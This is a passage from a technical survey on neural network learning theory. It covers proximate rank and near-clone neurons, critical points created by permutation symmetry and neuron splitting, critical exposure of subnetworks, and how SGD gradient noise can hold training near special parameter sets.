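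3. It adds up the outgoing weights in each group and deletes any group of m neurons whose total is within mε of zero. Neurons 5 and 6 have a total of 0.15, which is below 0.2, so they go. Changing their outgoing weights to 0.575 and −0.575 would make them cancel exactly.

Two groups remain, so the bound is 2, but the true proximate rank is 1. The point b = 1.08, c = 0.49 is within 0.1 of neurons 1, 2 and 3 in both coordinates, so all three can move there and merge into one neuron with outgoing weight 1.2 − 0.7 + 1.1 = 1.6. The algorithm overestimates the rank because it compares each neuron only with the first member of a group, whereas two neurons up to 2ε apart can both move to a point between them. If neuron 2 had come first in the list, the algorithm would have given a bound of 1.

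### Why exact computation is hard

Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether a network's proximate rank is at most r is *NP-complete*. One can quickly check a proposed grouping of the neurons, but a fast method that always finds a good grouping could be adapted to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer correctly for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

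The proof treats each neuron as a point in the plane with coordinates b and c. If all the weights are large enough to rule out deletion, the proximate rank is the smallest number of squares of side 2ε that cover all the points. Farrugia-Roberts turns a logical formula into points that a certain number of squares can cover only if some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. One small example uses 68 points and 34 squares.

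The cancellation of outgoing weights also makes the problem hard, separately. In a network without hidden biases, the points lie on a line, so sorting them gives the best cover quickly. The problem is still NP-complete, because finding groups whose outgoing weights cancel can be as hard as finding numbers in a list that add up to zero.

This result concerns the worst case, and its proof uses contrived networks. Trained networks may be much easier to measure. For example, the greedy algorithm gives the exact answer if no incoming weight is within ε of zero and the neurons, after the sign reversals, form clusters less than ε wide and more than 2ε apart. In that case, no square can cover neurons from two clusters. In general, a low greedy bound proves that a network is close to a low-rank parameter, but a network with a high bound may also be close to one.

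### How close chance comes

Suppose a network has 100 neurons with one input, and all incoming weights and biases are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The difference between two incoming weights then has variance 2 and density 1/√(4π) ≈ 0.282 at zero. The probability that they agree to within 0.01 is therefore about 0.02 × 0.282 ≈ 0.00564. The same holds for the biases, and there are 4,950 pairs of neurons, so the expected number of near-equal pairs is

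4,950 × 0.00564² ≈ 0.16.

Near-opposite pairs are equally common, which brings the total to 0.32. With ten inputs, eleven numbers must match, and the expected number of near-equal pairs is 4,950 × 0.00564¹¹, or about 10⁻²¹.

Proximate rank at ε = 0.01 has a higher baseline because neurons up to 0.02 apart can merge and single neurons can also be removed. The table gives expected numbers for a single-output network whose outgoing weights are also standard Gaussian.

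| Condition | One input | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs within 0.01, equal or opposite | 0.32 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Pairs within 0.02, equal or opposite | 1.3 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Neurons with all incoming weights within 0.01 of zero | 0.8 | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Neurons with outgoing weight within 0.01 of zero | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A random network with one input would thus lose about three of its 100 neurons, so a proximate rank of 97 after training would not be evidence of selection pressure. In a network with ten inputs, one neuron with a tiny outgoing weight would not be evidence either.

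These numbers follow the εᵏ rule for flat sets of codimension k. *On the volume of tubular neighborhoods of real algebraic varieties* (Lotz, 2012) proves a version for curved sets. If s independent polynomial equations define the set, the probability that a random point in a ball lies within ε of it is at most of order εˢ, with constants that depend on the dimension and the degree of the polynomials. *Hausdorff approximations and volume of tubes of singular algebraic sets* (2021) gives bounds that do not require the set to be smooth, which matters for matrices of reduced rank because the set they form is not smooth where the rank drops further.

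Reduced rank can be a weak sign of selection pressure. The distance from a matrix to the nearest one of lower rank is its smallest singular value, the least factor by which it stretches any vector. For a 100 × 100 matrix of standard Gaussian entries, this distance is typically about 0.05, and the change that lowers the rank is spread over 10,000 entries. Changing each entry by at most 0.01 is therefore usually enough to reduce the rank to 99. A much lower rank is a stronger sign, because the square matrices that fall short of full rank by j form a set of codimension j², so a shortfall of 10 has codimension 100.

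### Close weights give similar functions

Closeness in weights matters because it limits how much the function can differ. If every entry of a tanh network changes by at most ε, the input to each neuron's tanh changes by at most ε(|x| + 1). The slope of tanh is never above 1, so the output changes by at most

ε [1 + h + (|x| + 1) Σ|aᵢ|],

where h is the number of hidden neurons. For the six-neuron network above, this limit is about 1.9 at x = 1. The actual change is much smaller: the original network outputs about 0.31 and the one-neuron network about 0.14. Even so, the output falls by more than half, so a radius of 0.1 is too generous for this network.

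The limit grows with |x|, so the guarantee holds only for bounded inputs. For example, tanh(0.001x) is close to zero for moderate x but close to 1 at x = 10,000. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that for deeper networks with any continuous activation, the function on a bounded set of inputs also depends continuously on the weights.

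As networks get deeper, however, the guarantee can become too weak to be useful. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) quotes a limit of (W‖x‖ + 1)WL²Rᴸ⁻¹ε for ReLU networks with L layers and at most W neurons per layer, where ‖x‖ is the largest input and R limits the size of the weight matrices. With W = 100, L = 3, R = 2 and ‖x‖ = 1, the limit is about 360,000ε. Merging the neurons and comparing the outputs directly is safer in practice.

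### Similar functions can have distant weights

The converse is false, because a network can compute nearly the same function as a smaller one without being close to any reducible parameter. For example, a neuron with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 5 outputs tanh(x + 5), which varies by less than 0.001 for inputs between −1 and 1. A constant could replace the neuron, although none of its weights is near zero.

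Petersen and colleagues prove a more general failure. For networks with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer and any standard activation, they construct functions that shrink towards zero everywhere on a bounded set of inputs, while the weights needed to compute them grow without limit. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, give an example with two inputs:

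g(x) = k ReLU(kx₁) − k ReLU(kx₁ − x₂/k²).

For k = 100, this function stays below 0.01 in size when both inputs are between −1 and 1, yet any two-neuron network of this kind that computes it has a weight of at least 100 and is therefore far from the all-zero parameter. With the weights as written, however, the network is close to another special parameter, because its two neurons differ by only 0.0001 in one incoming weight and would cancel if they were identical. This example therefore shows that similar functions can have very different weights. It does not show that a compressible network can be far from all reducible parameters, but the neuron tanh(x + 5) does.

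Berner and colleagues also find conditions under which similar functions do have similar weights, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Each neuron's largest incoming and outgoing weights must be equal in size, and no two neurons may have parallel incoming weights. The functions must also have similar slopes, not just similar values. If their slopes differ by at most δ, one can choose weights for the second function within 4√δ of those of the first. But the ban on parallel weights excludes networks with exact clones, so the theorem is little help in measuring closeness to such networks.

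Redundancy can also be spread across many weights. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measure it by finding the directions in parameter space along which small changes most affect a trained network's outputs, then counting how many of these directions are needed to recover its performance. In one experiment, "student" networks learned to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Each neuron added to the student brought 21 more parameters, but the number of directions needed grew by 10.8 per neuron while the student was narrower than the teacher, and by 1.7 once it was wider. The number of parameters kept by three pruning methods, which remove individual weights or neurons, continued to grow even after the student became wider than the teacher.

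Matveev and colleagues infer that much of the redundancy does not line up with individual weights or neurons. A search for near-identical neurons could miss such redundancy. But refitting the output weights after pruning closed much of the gap, so part of the gap came from removing neurons without adjusting the others to compensate.

### Scale and normalised distances

A fixed ε is hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of the weights. If the incoming weights and biases in the one-input example had standard deviation 0.1 instead of 1, the expected number of pairs within 0.01 of each other would rise from 0.16 to about 16.

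ReLU networks have a further problem, because rescaling a neuron changes its weights but not its function. A neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 3 has the same effect as one with incoming weights (10, 20) and outgoing weight 0.3, although one of the weights differs by 18. Rescaling can also hide differences between neurons, since dividing every incoming weight by 1,000 and multiplying every outgoing weight by 1,000 makes the neurons' incoming weights almost identical. Gonon and colleagues point out that rescaling can make the ordinary distance between two parameters arbitrarily large without changing either function.

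One remedy is to rescale every hidden neuron so that its vector of incoming weights has length 1. Gonon and colleagues also propose comparing the products of weights along each path from input to output, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Both neurons in the example above have the products 3 and 6. If no weight changes sign between two networks, their outputs differ by at most the sum of the differences between their path products, multiplied by the larger of 1 and the largest input.

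*Stochastic Collapse* (2023), which looks for near-identical neurons in image networks, uses a relative distance between weight vectors:

dist(wᵢ, wⱼ) = 2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / (‖wᵢ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖²).

The distance is 0 for identical vectors, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for opposite ones of equal length. Multiplying both vectors by the same number does not change it, but multiplying only one does. For example, w and 10w are about 1.6 apart, although one neuron could replace two ReLU neurons with these incoming weights and biases. The study avoided this problem by replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation that lacks ReLU's rescaling symmetry.

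It counted two neurons as identical if the distance between their weight vectors was at most 10% of the vectors' length, and called this criterion stringent because the vectors have many entries. More entries do make chance matches much rarer. Among 100 random Gaussian vectors, the expected number of pairs that meet the criterion is about 12 if each vector has two entries and about 6 × 10⁻⁹ if each has eleven.

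### When a trained network is unusually close

A trained network is unusually close to a special one if it has more near-clones, or a lower proximate rank, than random networks with the same architecture and scale of weights. The radius should be small compared with typical weights, and small enough that merging near-clones barely changes the outputs.

Counting close pairs at several radii ε gives a stronger test than using only one. For random neurons with ten inputs, halving ε divides the expected number of close pairs by 2¹¹, or 2,048. If training has gathered neurons into a tight cluster, the number of close pairs within it hardly changes until ε is as small as the cluster.

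The choice of random networks for comparison also matters. Training might confine the incoming weights and biases of ten-input neurons to a plane without drawing any two neurons together. With the same Gaussian spread within that plane, the expected number of close pairs would be about 0.16, as with one input, instead of 10⁻²¹. A few close pairs would then be evidence of reduced rank but not of a separate tendency to form clones. Comparing the trained neurons with random ones that have the same variances and correlations can distinguish the two. Comparing the trained weights with the network's starting weights shows whether the closeness arose during training.

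## Why special networks are often critical points of the loss

Gradient descent slows down near critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Many special parameters are critical points because of the network's symmetries. But symmetry alone does not determine whether a critical point attracts or repels training.

### Sets that training cannot leave

Let P be the transformation that swaps two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights. The swap does not change the loss, so L(Pθ) = L(θ) for every parameter θ. Differentiating both sides gives

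∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ),

which means that swapping the neurons also swaps their entries in the gradient. If the two neurons are identical, then Pθ = θ and so ∇L(θ) = P∇L(θ). The gradient therefore has the same entries for both neurons, which is why copied neurons stay identical throughout training. The parameters with these two neurons identical form an *invariant set*, a set that training cannot leave once inside. *Stochastic Collapse* points out that this holds for any batch size, step size and choice of examples, because the loss on each single example has the same symmetry. Weight decay does not break it either, since the sum of squared weights is the same after a swap.

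Sign reversals work in the same way. Reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's weights leaves the parameter unchanged only if those weights are all zero, so the parameters where they are all zero also form an invariant set. This set is also invariant for activations that are not odd, such as GELU, if σ(0) = 0, because a neuron whose weights are all zero then still has zero gradient.

A fully connected network with m layers of weights has m − 1 hidden layers. If each hidden layer has k neurons, there are (m − 1)k invariant sets in which one neuron has only zero weights, and (m − 1)k(k − 1)/2 in which two neurons are identical. With m = 3 and k = 100, there are 200 sets of the first kind and 9,900 of the second.

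On an invariant set of this kind, the gradient has no component pointing out of the set. A parameter that minimises the loss within the set therefore has zero gradient in the whole parameter space. In an arbitrary flat subspace, the point with the lowest loss can still have a nonzero gradient pointing out of the subspace.

Symmetry removes the slope across the set but does not determine the curvature. For example, swapping p and q does not change the function

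L(p, q) = (p + q − 2)² + c(p − q)².

On the diagonal p = q, the loss is lowest at (1, 1), which is a critical point for every value of c. Over a time t, gradient flow multiplies the difference p − q by e^(−4ct). The difference therefore shrinks if c is positive, making (1, 1) a minimum, and grows if c is negative, making it a saddle.

### A critical point for every dataset

The network f(x) = w₂σ(w₁x), with σ(0) = 0, has a critical point at the origin whatever the data, because all the weights of its only neuron are zero there. Near the origin, f(x) is approximately σ′(0)w₁w₂x, so the loss L = ½ Σ (f(x) − y)² is approximately

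L ≈ ½ Σ y² − σ′(0) w₁w₂ Σ xy.

If σ′(0) and Σxy are both non-zero, a small step from the origin lowers the loss when w₁w₂ has one sign and raises it when w₁w₂ has the other, so the origin is a saddle. With tanh and a single example x = y = 1, the loss is 0.5 at the origin, about 0.490 at (0.1, 0.1) and about 0.510 at (0.1, −0.1).

Other special parameters of this network are usually not critical points. If w₂ = 0 and w₁ ≠ 0, the network still computes zero, but the derivative with respect to w₂ is −Σ yσ(w₁x), which is rarely zero. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, call all the points with w₁w₂ = 0 the critical set, but by "critical" they mean that data cannot distinguish these parameters, not that the gradient is zero.

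### Splitting a neuron

Swap symmetry gives critical points at which two neurons have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, found that each such point lies on a line of critical points.

Their construction starts from a critical point of a small network and replaces one neuron with two copies. Both copies keep the neuron's incoming weight b and bias c, and they split its outgoing weight a into γa and (1 − γ)a, where γ can be any real number. The network still computes the same function, so the error e = f(x) − y on each example is unchanged. The derivatives of the loss for the first copy at the new parameter are as follows.

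| Weight of the first copy | Derivative in the large network | In terms of the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight | Σ e σ(bx + c) | ∂L/∂a |
| Incoming weight | γa Σ e σ′(bx + c) x | γ ∂L/∂b |
| Bias | γa Σ e σ′(bx + c) | γ ∂L/∂c |

All three derivatives are zero because the small network's derivatives are zero. The same holds for the second copy, with 1 − γ in place of γ. So every value of γ gives a critical point, but only γ = ½ makes the two neurons identical in every weight. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) extends the construction to a hidden layer of a deep network.

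*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to split a neuron in a ReLU network, which divides the incoming weights between the copies and gives each copy the full outgoing weight. For example, 3 ReLU(2x) equals 3 ReLU(0.5x) + 3 ReLU(1.5x). The gradient of each copied outgoing weight is again the original gradient times that copy's share of the incoming weights, so a critical point stays critical.

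Splitting neurons into more copies gives planes and higher-dimensional flat sets of critical points. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) quotes a theorem by Simsek and colleagues (2021) on the number of these sets. In a network with m neurons, an irreducible critical point with r neurons gives rise to a separate flat set of dimension m − r for each way of assigning the m neurons to the r originals so that every original has at least one copy. Going from 2 neurons to 3 gives 6 lines, and going from 10 to 12 gives more than six billion planes. Critical points with clones are therefore abundant, although these sets all have measure zero.

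### Lines that attract on one part and repel on another

Whether training approaches such a line depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. Take a neuron with one input and no bias, at a local minimum of the small network. Change the incoming weight of the first copy by (1 − γ)u and that of the second by −γu, so that their difference is u. To first order, the effects on the output cancel. What remains changes the loss by about

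½ γ(1 − γ) h u², where h = a Σ e σ″(bx) x².

The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive when γ is between 0 and 1, and negative when γ is below 0 or above 1. If h is positive, separating the copies raises the loss when both receive a positive share of the outgoing weight, and lowers it when one share is negative. If h is negative, the opposite happens.

With several inputs, h becomes a matrix. Ding, Li and Sun (2026) call it the inner Hessian in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*. It is positive definite if it gives a positive value for every direction in which the copies can separate, negative definite if every value is negative, and indefinite if both signs occur. For smooth activations, a single output and a local minimum that does not fit the data perfectly, Ding and colleagues classify the points on the line as follows.

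| Inner Hessian | γ between 0 and 1 | γ equal to 0 or 1 | γ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive definite | Local minimum | Saddle | Saddle |
| Negative definite | Saddle | Saddle | Local minimum |
| Indefinite | Saddle | Saddle | Saddle |

With three copies, if the inner Hessian is positive definite, the shares must all be positive to give a local minimum, as with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If it is negative definite, one share must be positive and the other two negative, as with 3, −1 and −1. Shares such as 1, 1 and −1 give a saddle whenever the inner Hessian is non-zero. Ding and colleagues also prove that splitting a saddle always gives saddles, so only minima of the small network can produce minima with clones.

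Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, worked out how training moves near the line in a network with two hidden neurons and one output. The merged neuron quickly settles at the best fit that a single neuron can achieve, while the difference u and the share γ change slowly. In the one-input case, gradient flow changes u at the rate

du/dt = −2γ(1 − γ) h u.

Tsutsui's *Centre manifold analysis of plateau phenomena in learning of three-layer perceptron* gives a numerical example in which two tanh neurons without biases learn the function 2 tanh(x) − tanh(4x). The best fit with one neuron has an incoming weight of about 0.472 and an outgoing weight of about 1.134, and h is about 0.050. So the part of the line with γ between 0 and 1 attracts, even though the two neurons can fit the function exactly elsewhere. The attraction is weak. At γ = ½, the equation above implies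 that 1,000 steps of size 0.05 leave about 29% of a small initial difference between the neurons. In simulations from 50 starting points near the line, the merged neuron settled in well under 1,000 steps, while u and γ changed slowly.

A measure-zero set can have a basin of attraction with positive volume. In Tsutsui's example, the parameter space has four dimensions and the line has one. Around each point of the attracting part of the line, training shrinks displacements in the other three directions, so a tube of starting points around that part converges to the line. Because this tube has positive volume, a random start under gradient flow has a positive probability of converging to a network with two clones, though it never reaches one in finite time.

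Amari and colleagues call such a line a Milnor attractor. It attracts a set of starting points with positive volume, yet other starting points arbitrarily close to it move away. The attraction may also be temporary. Randomly chosen examples make γ drift, and once it passes 0 or 1, the neurons separate and the loss falls again. Until then the loss barely changes, which produces a long plateau in the training curve. (Gradient noise can also do the opposite and turn a saddle into an attractor.)

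According to *An analysis on negative curvature induced by singularity in multi-layer neural-network learning*, such a plateau can look like a minimum, but the Hessian tends to have directions of negative curvature near singular points. This suggests a way to escape the plateau.

Maleknia and Sato instead treat the plateaus as saddles that training passes on its way to the best fit to noisy data. They conclude that training fails to reach this fit only from a measure-zero set of starting points, those with identical neurons. They prove that the best fit is unique up to symmetry under certain conditions, but they do not rule out convergence to other local minima. In their model with one input and two neurons, the line from the best one-neuron fit has an attracting part whenever h is non-zero, so their conclusion seems too strong.

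These local minima are also consistent with the theorem by Ribot and colleagues, which says that a function from a narrower network is a best fit among nearby functions only if it equals the target. The theorem compares nearby functions, and these need not have nearby parameters. At γ = ½, there may be no small change to the weights that lowers the loss, while at γ = 2, where the network computes the same function, some small changes do. Training can therefore get stuck at clones even though the network can compute arbitrarily similar functions with lower loss.

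If a single neuron can fit the data exactly, all errors on the line are zero, so h is zero and every point on the line is a global minimum. Amari and colleagues show that u then shrinks at a rate proportional to u³. If du/dt = −u³, for example, a difference of 0.1 falls to 0.01 at about t = 5,000, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 100 times as long as the one before.

### Networks with several outputs

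The attracting part usually disappears when the network has two or more outputs. With one output, the gradient for the incoming weight is a Σ eσ′(bx)x. If a is non-zero, the sum Σ eσ′(bx)x must vanish at a critical point. With several outputs, each output i has its own outgoing weight aᵢ and its own sum

gᵢ = Σ eᵢ σ′(bx) x,

and only the weighted total Σ aᵢgᵢ has to vanish. Individual sums can remain non-zero. Suppose g₁ is non-zero. Separate the incoming weights of the copies by u as before, then add ε to the first copy's outgoing weight for output 1 and subtract ε from the second copy's. The loss now changes by about

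½ γ(1 − γ) h u² + ε g₁ u,

where h now sums over all outputs. Whatever the sign of h, one can make this negative by choosing ε with the right sign and large compared with u. Tsutsui states the general theorem: if any of these sums is non-zero at a local minimum of the one-neuron network, every point on the line is a saddle.

Amari and colleagues compared networks with 1,000 inputs, two hidden neurons and either one or two outputs. With one output, the incoming weights of the two neurons became closely aligned over roughly the first 2,000 steps, and the loss stayed on a plateau. With two outputs, the alignment did not increase and the plateau was slightly milder. They conclude that singular regions that attract training are not a serious problem for large networks, although saddles with very small curvatures can still slow training.

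This weakens the case for clones in ordinary classifiers, which have many outputs. Clones are still possible when a smaller network fits the data exactly, because all the errors are then zero, and so are all the sums gᵢ. The theorem also applies only to the loss without added penalties or gradient noise.

### Critical exposure

Splitting shows that a given small network leads to critical points in a larger one, but not how often special parameters are critical when the target varies. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) answers this question for networks with polynomial activation functions.

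The idea resembles finding the nearest point of a polygon. Suppose the polygon is a square with sides of length 1, and a target is chosen uniformly from a larger square with sides of length 3 and the same centre. The larger square is a 3-by-3 grid of unit squares with the original in the middle. If the target lies in one of the grid's four corner squares, the nearest point of the original square is one of its corners. This happens with probability 4/9, although the corners are only four points. A single point in the middle of a side is nearest only to targets on one line perpendicular to that side, which a random target almost never hits.

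The functions that a polynomial network can compute form a curved surface in a finite-dimensional space of polynomials. With enough varied data, minimising the mean squared error is equivalent to minimising a distance between the network's function and a target polynomial u. A parameter is critical if the difference between its function and u is perpendicular to every direction in which small changes to the weights can move the function. Shahverdi and colleagues call a set of parameters *critically exposed* if it contains a critical point for every target in some open region. For a random target, such a set contains a critical point with positive probability.

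Sparse subnetworks of fully connected networks are critically exposed if σ(0) = 0. In these subnetworks, some hidden neurons have all their incoming and outgoing weights set to zero, and each hidden layer keeps at least one other neuron. The proof counts dimensions. Let N be the dimension of the space of polynomials and q the dimension of the set of functions that the subnetwork can compute.

1. Small changes to the weights of a removed neuron do not affect the function to first order, because its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. At a typical parameter of the subnetwork, only q independent directions therefore move the function.
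2. The targets that make this parameter critical must differ from its function in a direction perpendicular to those q directions. They form a flat set of dimension N − q.
3. Varying the subnetwork's function adds q dimensions, so all these targets together have dimension q + (N − q) = N and include an open region.

For example, with N = 50 and q = 15, each function the subnetwork can compute gives a critical point for a 35-dimensional set of targets. Across the 15-dimensional family of functions, these sets fill all 15 + 35 = 50 dimensions of the target space. If the larger network could move the function in 20 independent directions at each of these parameters, the total would be 15 + 30 = 45, and a random target would miss these sets.

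If σ(0) is not zero, the theorem holds for a different kind of subnetwork, in which a removed neuron has zero outgoing weights and the same incoming weights as another neuron. This is the γ = 0 endpoint of Fukumizu and Amari's line.

Shahverdi and colleagues offer critical exposure as a geometric explanation of why training tends to discard neurons. But they do not determine whether the critical points are minima or saddles, and say that this would be needed to identify the true attractors. Calculations for networks with one hidden layer suggest that many are saddles. If a removed neuron receives small incoming weights w and a small outgoing weight v, the loss changes by about

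σ′(0) v Σ e (w · x).

This can have either sign when σ′(0) ≠ 0 and Σ ex is non-zero in some input coordinate, meaning that the subnetwork's remaining errors correlate with that input. The subnetwork is then a saddle, just as the origin is when Σxy is non-zero. The end points with γ = 0 are also saddles in the classification by Ding and colleagues, which covers a single output. Critical exposure therefore implies that training can stall near subnetworks for many datasets, but not that plain gradient descent converges to them.

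### Convolutional networks

Shahverdi and colleagues find the opposite for convolutional networks with one filter per layer. Each layer applies the same short list of weights, called the filter, at every position of its input. A smaller network corresponds to a filter with zeros at one end.

When a filter entry is zero, changing it still changes the filter's output. For the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the derivative with respect to w₂ is x₂, even when w₂ = 0. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that, for generic polynomial activations of high enough degree with σ(0) = 0, changing each weight of a convolutional network moves its function in an independent direction, unless the network computes zero. If the network has p weights, the space of targets has dimension N, and a special set has dimension q < p, then the targets that make some member of the set critical have dimension at most q + (N − p), which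 is less than N. No such set is therefore critically exposed, except for sets that include the zero function. They cite as support an experiment by Blumenfeld and colleagues (2020), in which convolutional networks that started with almost all weights at zero still learned well.

This result does not apply to most practical convolutional networks, which have many filters per layer. Swapping two filters in the same layer, along with the weights that use their outputs, leaves the function unchanged, so the argument for invariant sets applies to these networks.

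### Singularities that are not subnetworks

The geometric explanation also assumes that the singular points of the surface of functions are simple networks. A singular point is one where the surface is not smooth, such as a corner, a cusp or a place where it crosses itself. Shahverdi and colleagues show that subnetworks of fully connected networks often give singular points, but leave open whether all singular points arise this way.

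Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, shows that some do not. The smallest example in the paper has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and two outputs, and each neuron squares its input. It computes the pair of functions

(x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)².

One way to compute (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)² is to compute x² and y² in the first hidden layer, then square their sum and their difference in the second. Another way is to start with (x + y)² and (x − y)². Half their sum is x² + y², and half their difference is 2xy. Squaring these gives (x² + y²)² and 4x²y², and subtracting 4x²y² from (x² + y²)² gives (x² − y²)². For x = 2 and y = 1, both networks output 25 and 9.

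Neither network has an inactive or redundant neuron, and swapping or rescaling neurons cannot turn one into the other. Graziani works with complex weights, which allow a third solution. The surface of functions has dimension 8, but the directions available at two of the three solutions together span at least 9 dimensions, so the surface cannot be smooth at this function. Graziani calls such points *exceptional singularities* and confirms by exact computation that they occur in nineteen architectures. The construction depends on squaring, and Graziani conjectures that exceptional singularities disappear when the activation has a high enough degree.

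A singular point therefore need not be a simpler network, so training that is attracted to singularities would not always favour simplicity. Graziani does not address whether exceptional singularities are critically exposed. For the small example, the dimension count suggests that they are not. At each of its solutions, changing the weights can move the function in 8 independent directions, as at a typical parameter, while the singular functions nearby form a set of dimension less than 8. The targets that make these parameters critical therefore have zero volume, as in the convolutional case.

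## How gradient noise can hold training near a special network

The gradient that SGD estimates at each step differs randomly from the full gradient. This noise can hold training near an invariant set of measure zero, such as the set where two neurons are identical, even when moving away from the set would lower the loss.

### Noise that vanishes on the set

On an invariant set, no single example's gradient points out of the set, so gradient noise can't move the network off it. The networks in which two given neurons are identical form one such set. If the two neurons differ slightly, each example's gradient has a component pointing toward or away from the set. For smooth losses, this component is roughly proportional to the difference between the neurons, so the noise in this direction grows with distance from the set.

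The symmetric function (p + q − 2)² + c(p − q)² shows what such noise can do if c differs between examples. A gradient step of size η on one example multiplies p − q by 1 − 4ηc. Suppose c is 1 for half of the examples and −1.5 for the other half. The average of c is then −0.25, so (1, 1) is a saddle of the full loss.

With η = 0.125, full gradient descent multiplies the difference by 1.125 at every step. SGD with one example per step multiplies it by either 0.5 or 1.75. The product of these two factors is 0.875, so the difference usually shrinks over many steps. After 100 SGD steps, 50 with each factor, it is about 0.0013 times its starting value, whereas 100 steps of full gradient descent make it about 130,000 times larger.

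Whether SGD leaves the saddle depends on the step size. With η = 0.025, the two factors are 0.9 and 1.15. Their product is 1.035, which is greater than 1, so SGD leaves the saddle too.

### A threshold for attraction

Theorists often approximate SGD with an equation in continuous time. Close to an invariant set, a simple version for the distance θ from the set is

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB.

Here μ is the rate at which gradient flow would move θ away from zero, and ζ is the strength of the noise relative to θ. B is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a time t has mean 0 and variance t. Both terms are zero when θ = 0.

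The logarithm of θ shows whether zero attracts. For a small relative change r, log(1 + r) is approximately r − r²/2. Over a short time dt, r has average μ dt and r² has average ζ² dt, so log θ drifts at the rate

μ − ζ²/2.

The term ζ²/2 is subtracted because equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original value. Zero attracts θ when μ < ζ²/2. With μ = 1 and ζ = 1.5, the drift of log θ is 1 − 1.125 = −0.125. The median of θ then falls as e^(−0.125t), while its average grows as e^t because a few runs become very large.

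Chen, Kunin and colleagues made this mechanism the centre of *Stochastic Collapse*. They illustrate it with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at √μ and −√μ and a local maximum at zero, and they add noise of strength ζθ. For positive starting values, the long-run density of θ is proportional to

θ^(2μ/ζ² − 2) e^(−θ²/ζ²).

With μ = 1, this density peaks at √(1 − ζ²) when ζ is below 1, so the peak moves from the loss minimum towards zero as the noise grows. When ζ is between 1 and √2, the density is highest at zero, but θ still takes other values. When ζ is above √2, the area under the curve is infinite, and the distribution collapses onto zero, the local maximum of the loss.

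Chen and colleagues simulated this equation with μ = 1.5, which puts the threshold at √3, or about 1.73. They ran 10,000 simulations at each noise level, and the share that ended within 10⁻¹⁵ of zero rose suddenly near the threshold. In exact arithmetic no run reaches zero in finite time, because log θ stays finite.

A set counts as attractive here if training that starts close enough to it stays nearby forever with any desired probability below one. "Close enough" can be a severe demand. In the equation for dθ, a run that starts at distance δ ever reaches a larger distance ε with probability

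(δ/ε)^(1 − 2μ/ζ²).

Noise holds training only weakly when ζ is just above the threshold. With μ = 1 and ζ = 1.5, the exponent is 1/9, so a run that starts at distance ε/1,000 from the special network still reaches distance ε with probability 0.46. Lowering that probability to 0.01 requires starting at distance ε/10¹⁸. With ζ = 2.5, the exponent is 0.68, and a run that starts at ε/1,000 reaches ε with probability of about 0.009. In the example with two minima, runs that leave eventually return, because the loss rises steeply for large θ. In a real network, a run that leaves may find a good fit elsewhere and stay there.

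For SGD, ζ² is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so larger steps or smaller batches should let training settle at steeper maxima and saddles.

### Why theorems on noisy escape do not apply

Many theorems show that noise helps gradient descent leave saddles, provided the noise stays active at the saddle. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions, which are that the noise must excite the unstable directions and the loss must be sufficiently regular.

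If the noise has constant strength s, then dθ = μθ dt + s dB. A run that starts at zero soon moves to a distance of about s, which then grows as e^(μt). With μ = 1 and s = 0.001, the distance reaches 1 after about seven units of time. If the noise is proportional to θ, a run that starts at zero never leaves, and a run that starts near zero gets only small pushes from the noise.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023, *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*) call a saddle Type-II if the gradient noise vanishes in every direction of escape. They point out that the literature on escape often assumes noise that does not vanish. In their experiment with a ReLU network, every run immediately started to leave a saddle with active noise, but runs started to leave a saddle created by swap symmetry only after a considerable delay.

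Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle. This does not settle the question either, because their theorem concerns gradient descent without noise, where the average curvature alone determines whether a small displacement grows.

Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, show a related contrast. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites a result by Wang and Jacot (2023) that SGD noise does not let weight matrices jump from lower to higher rank, but that such jumps have a positive probability under the noise of a Langevin process, a standard model of random motion down a slope.

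### An exact condition for discrete steps

The continuous-time equation is an approximation, and it may be poor for the large step sizes at which attraction matters most. Ziyin and colleagues work with the discrete steps instead. Suppose that each batch multiplies the distance from the set by 1 − ηh, where h is a random curvature that depends on the batch. They prove that the distance converges to zero in probability if and only if

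E[log |1 − ηh|] < 0,

where E denotes the average over batches. Convergence in probability means that the chance of being further away than any fixed distance tends to zero. When η is small, the condition is approximately

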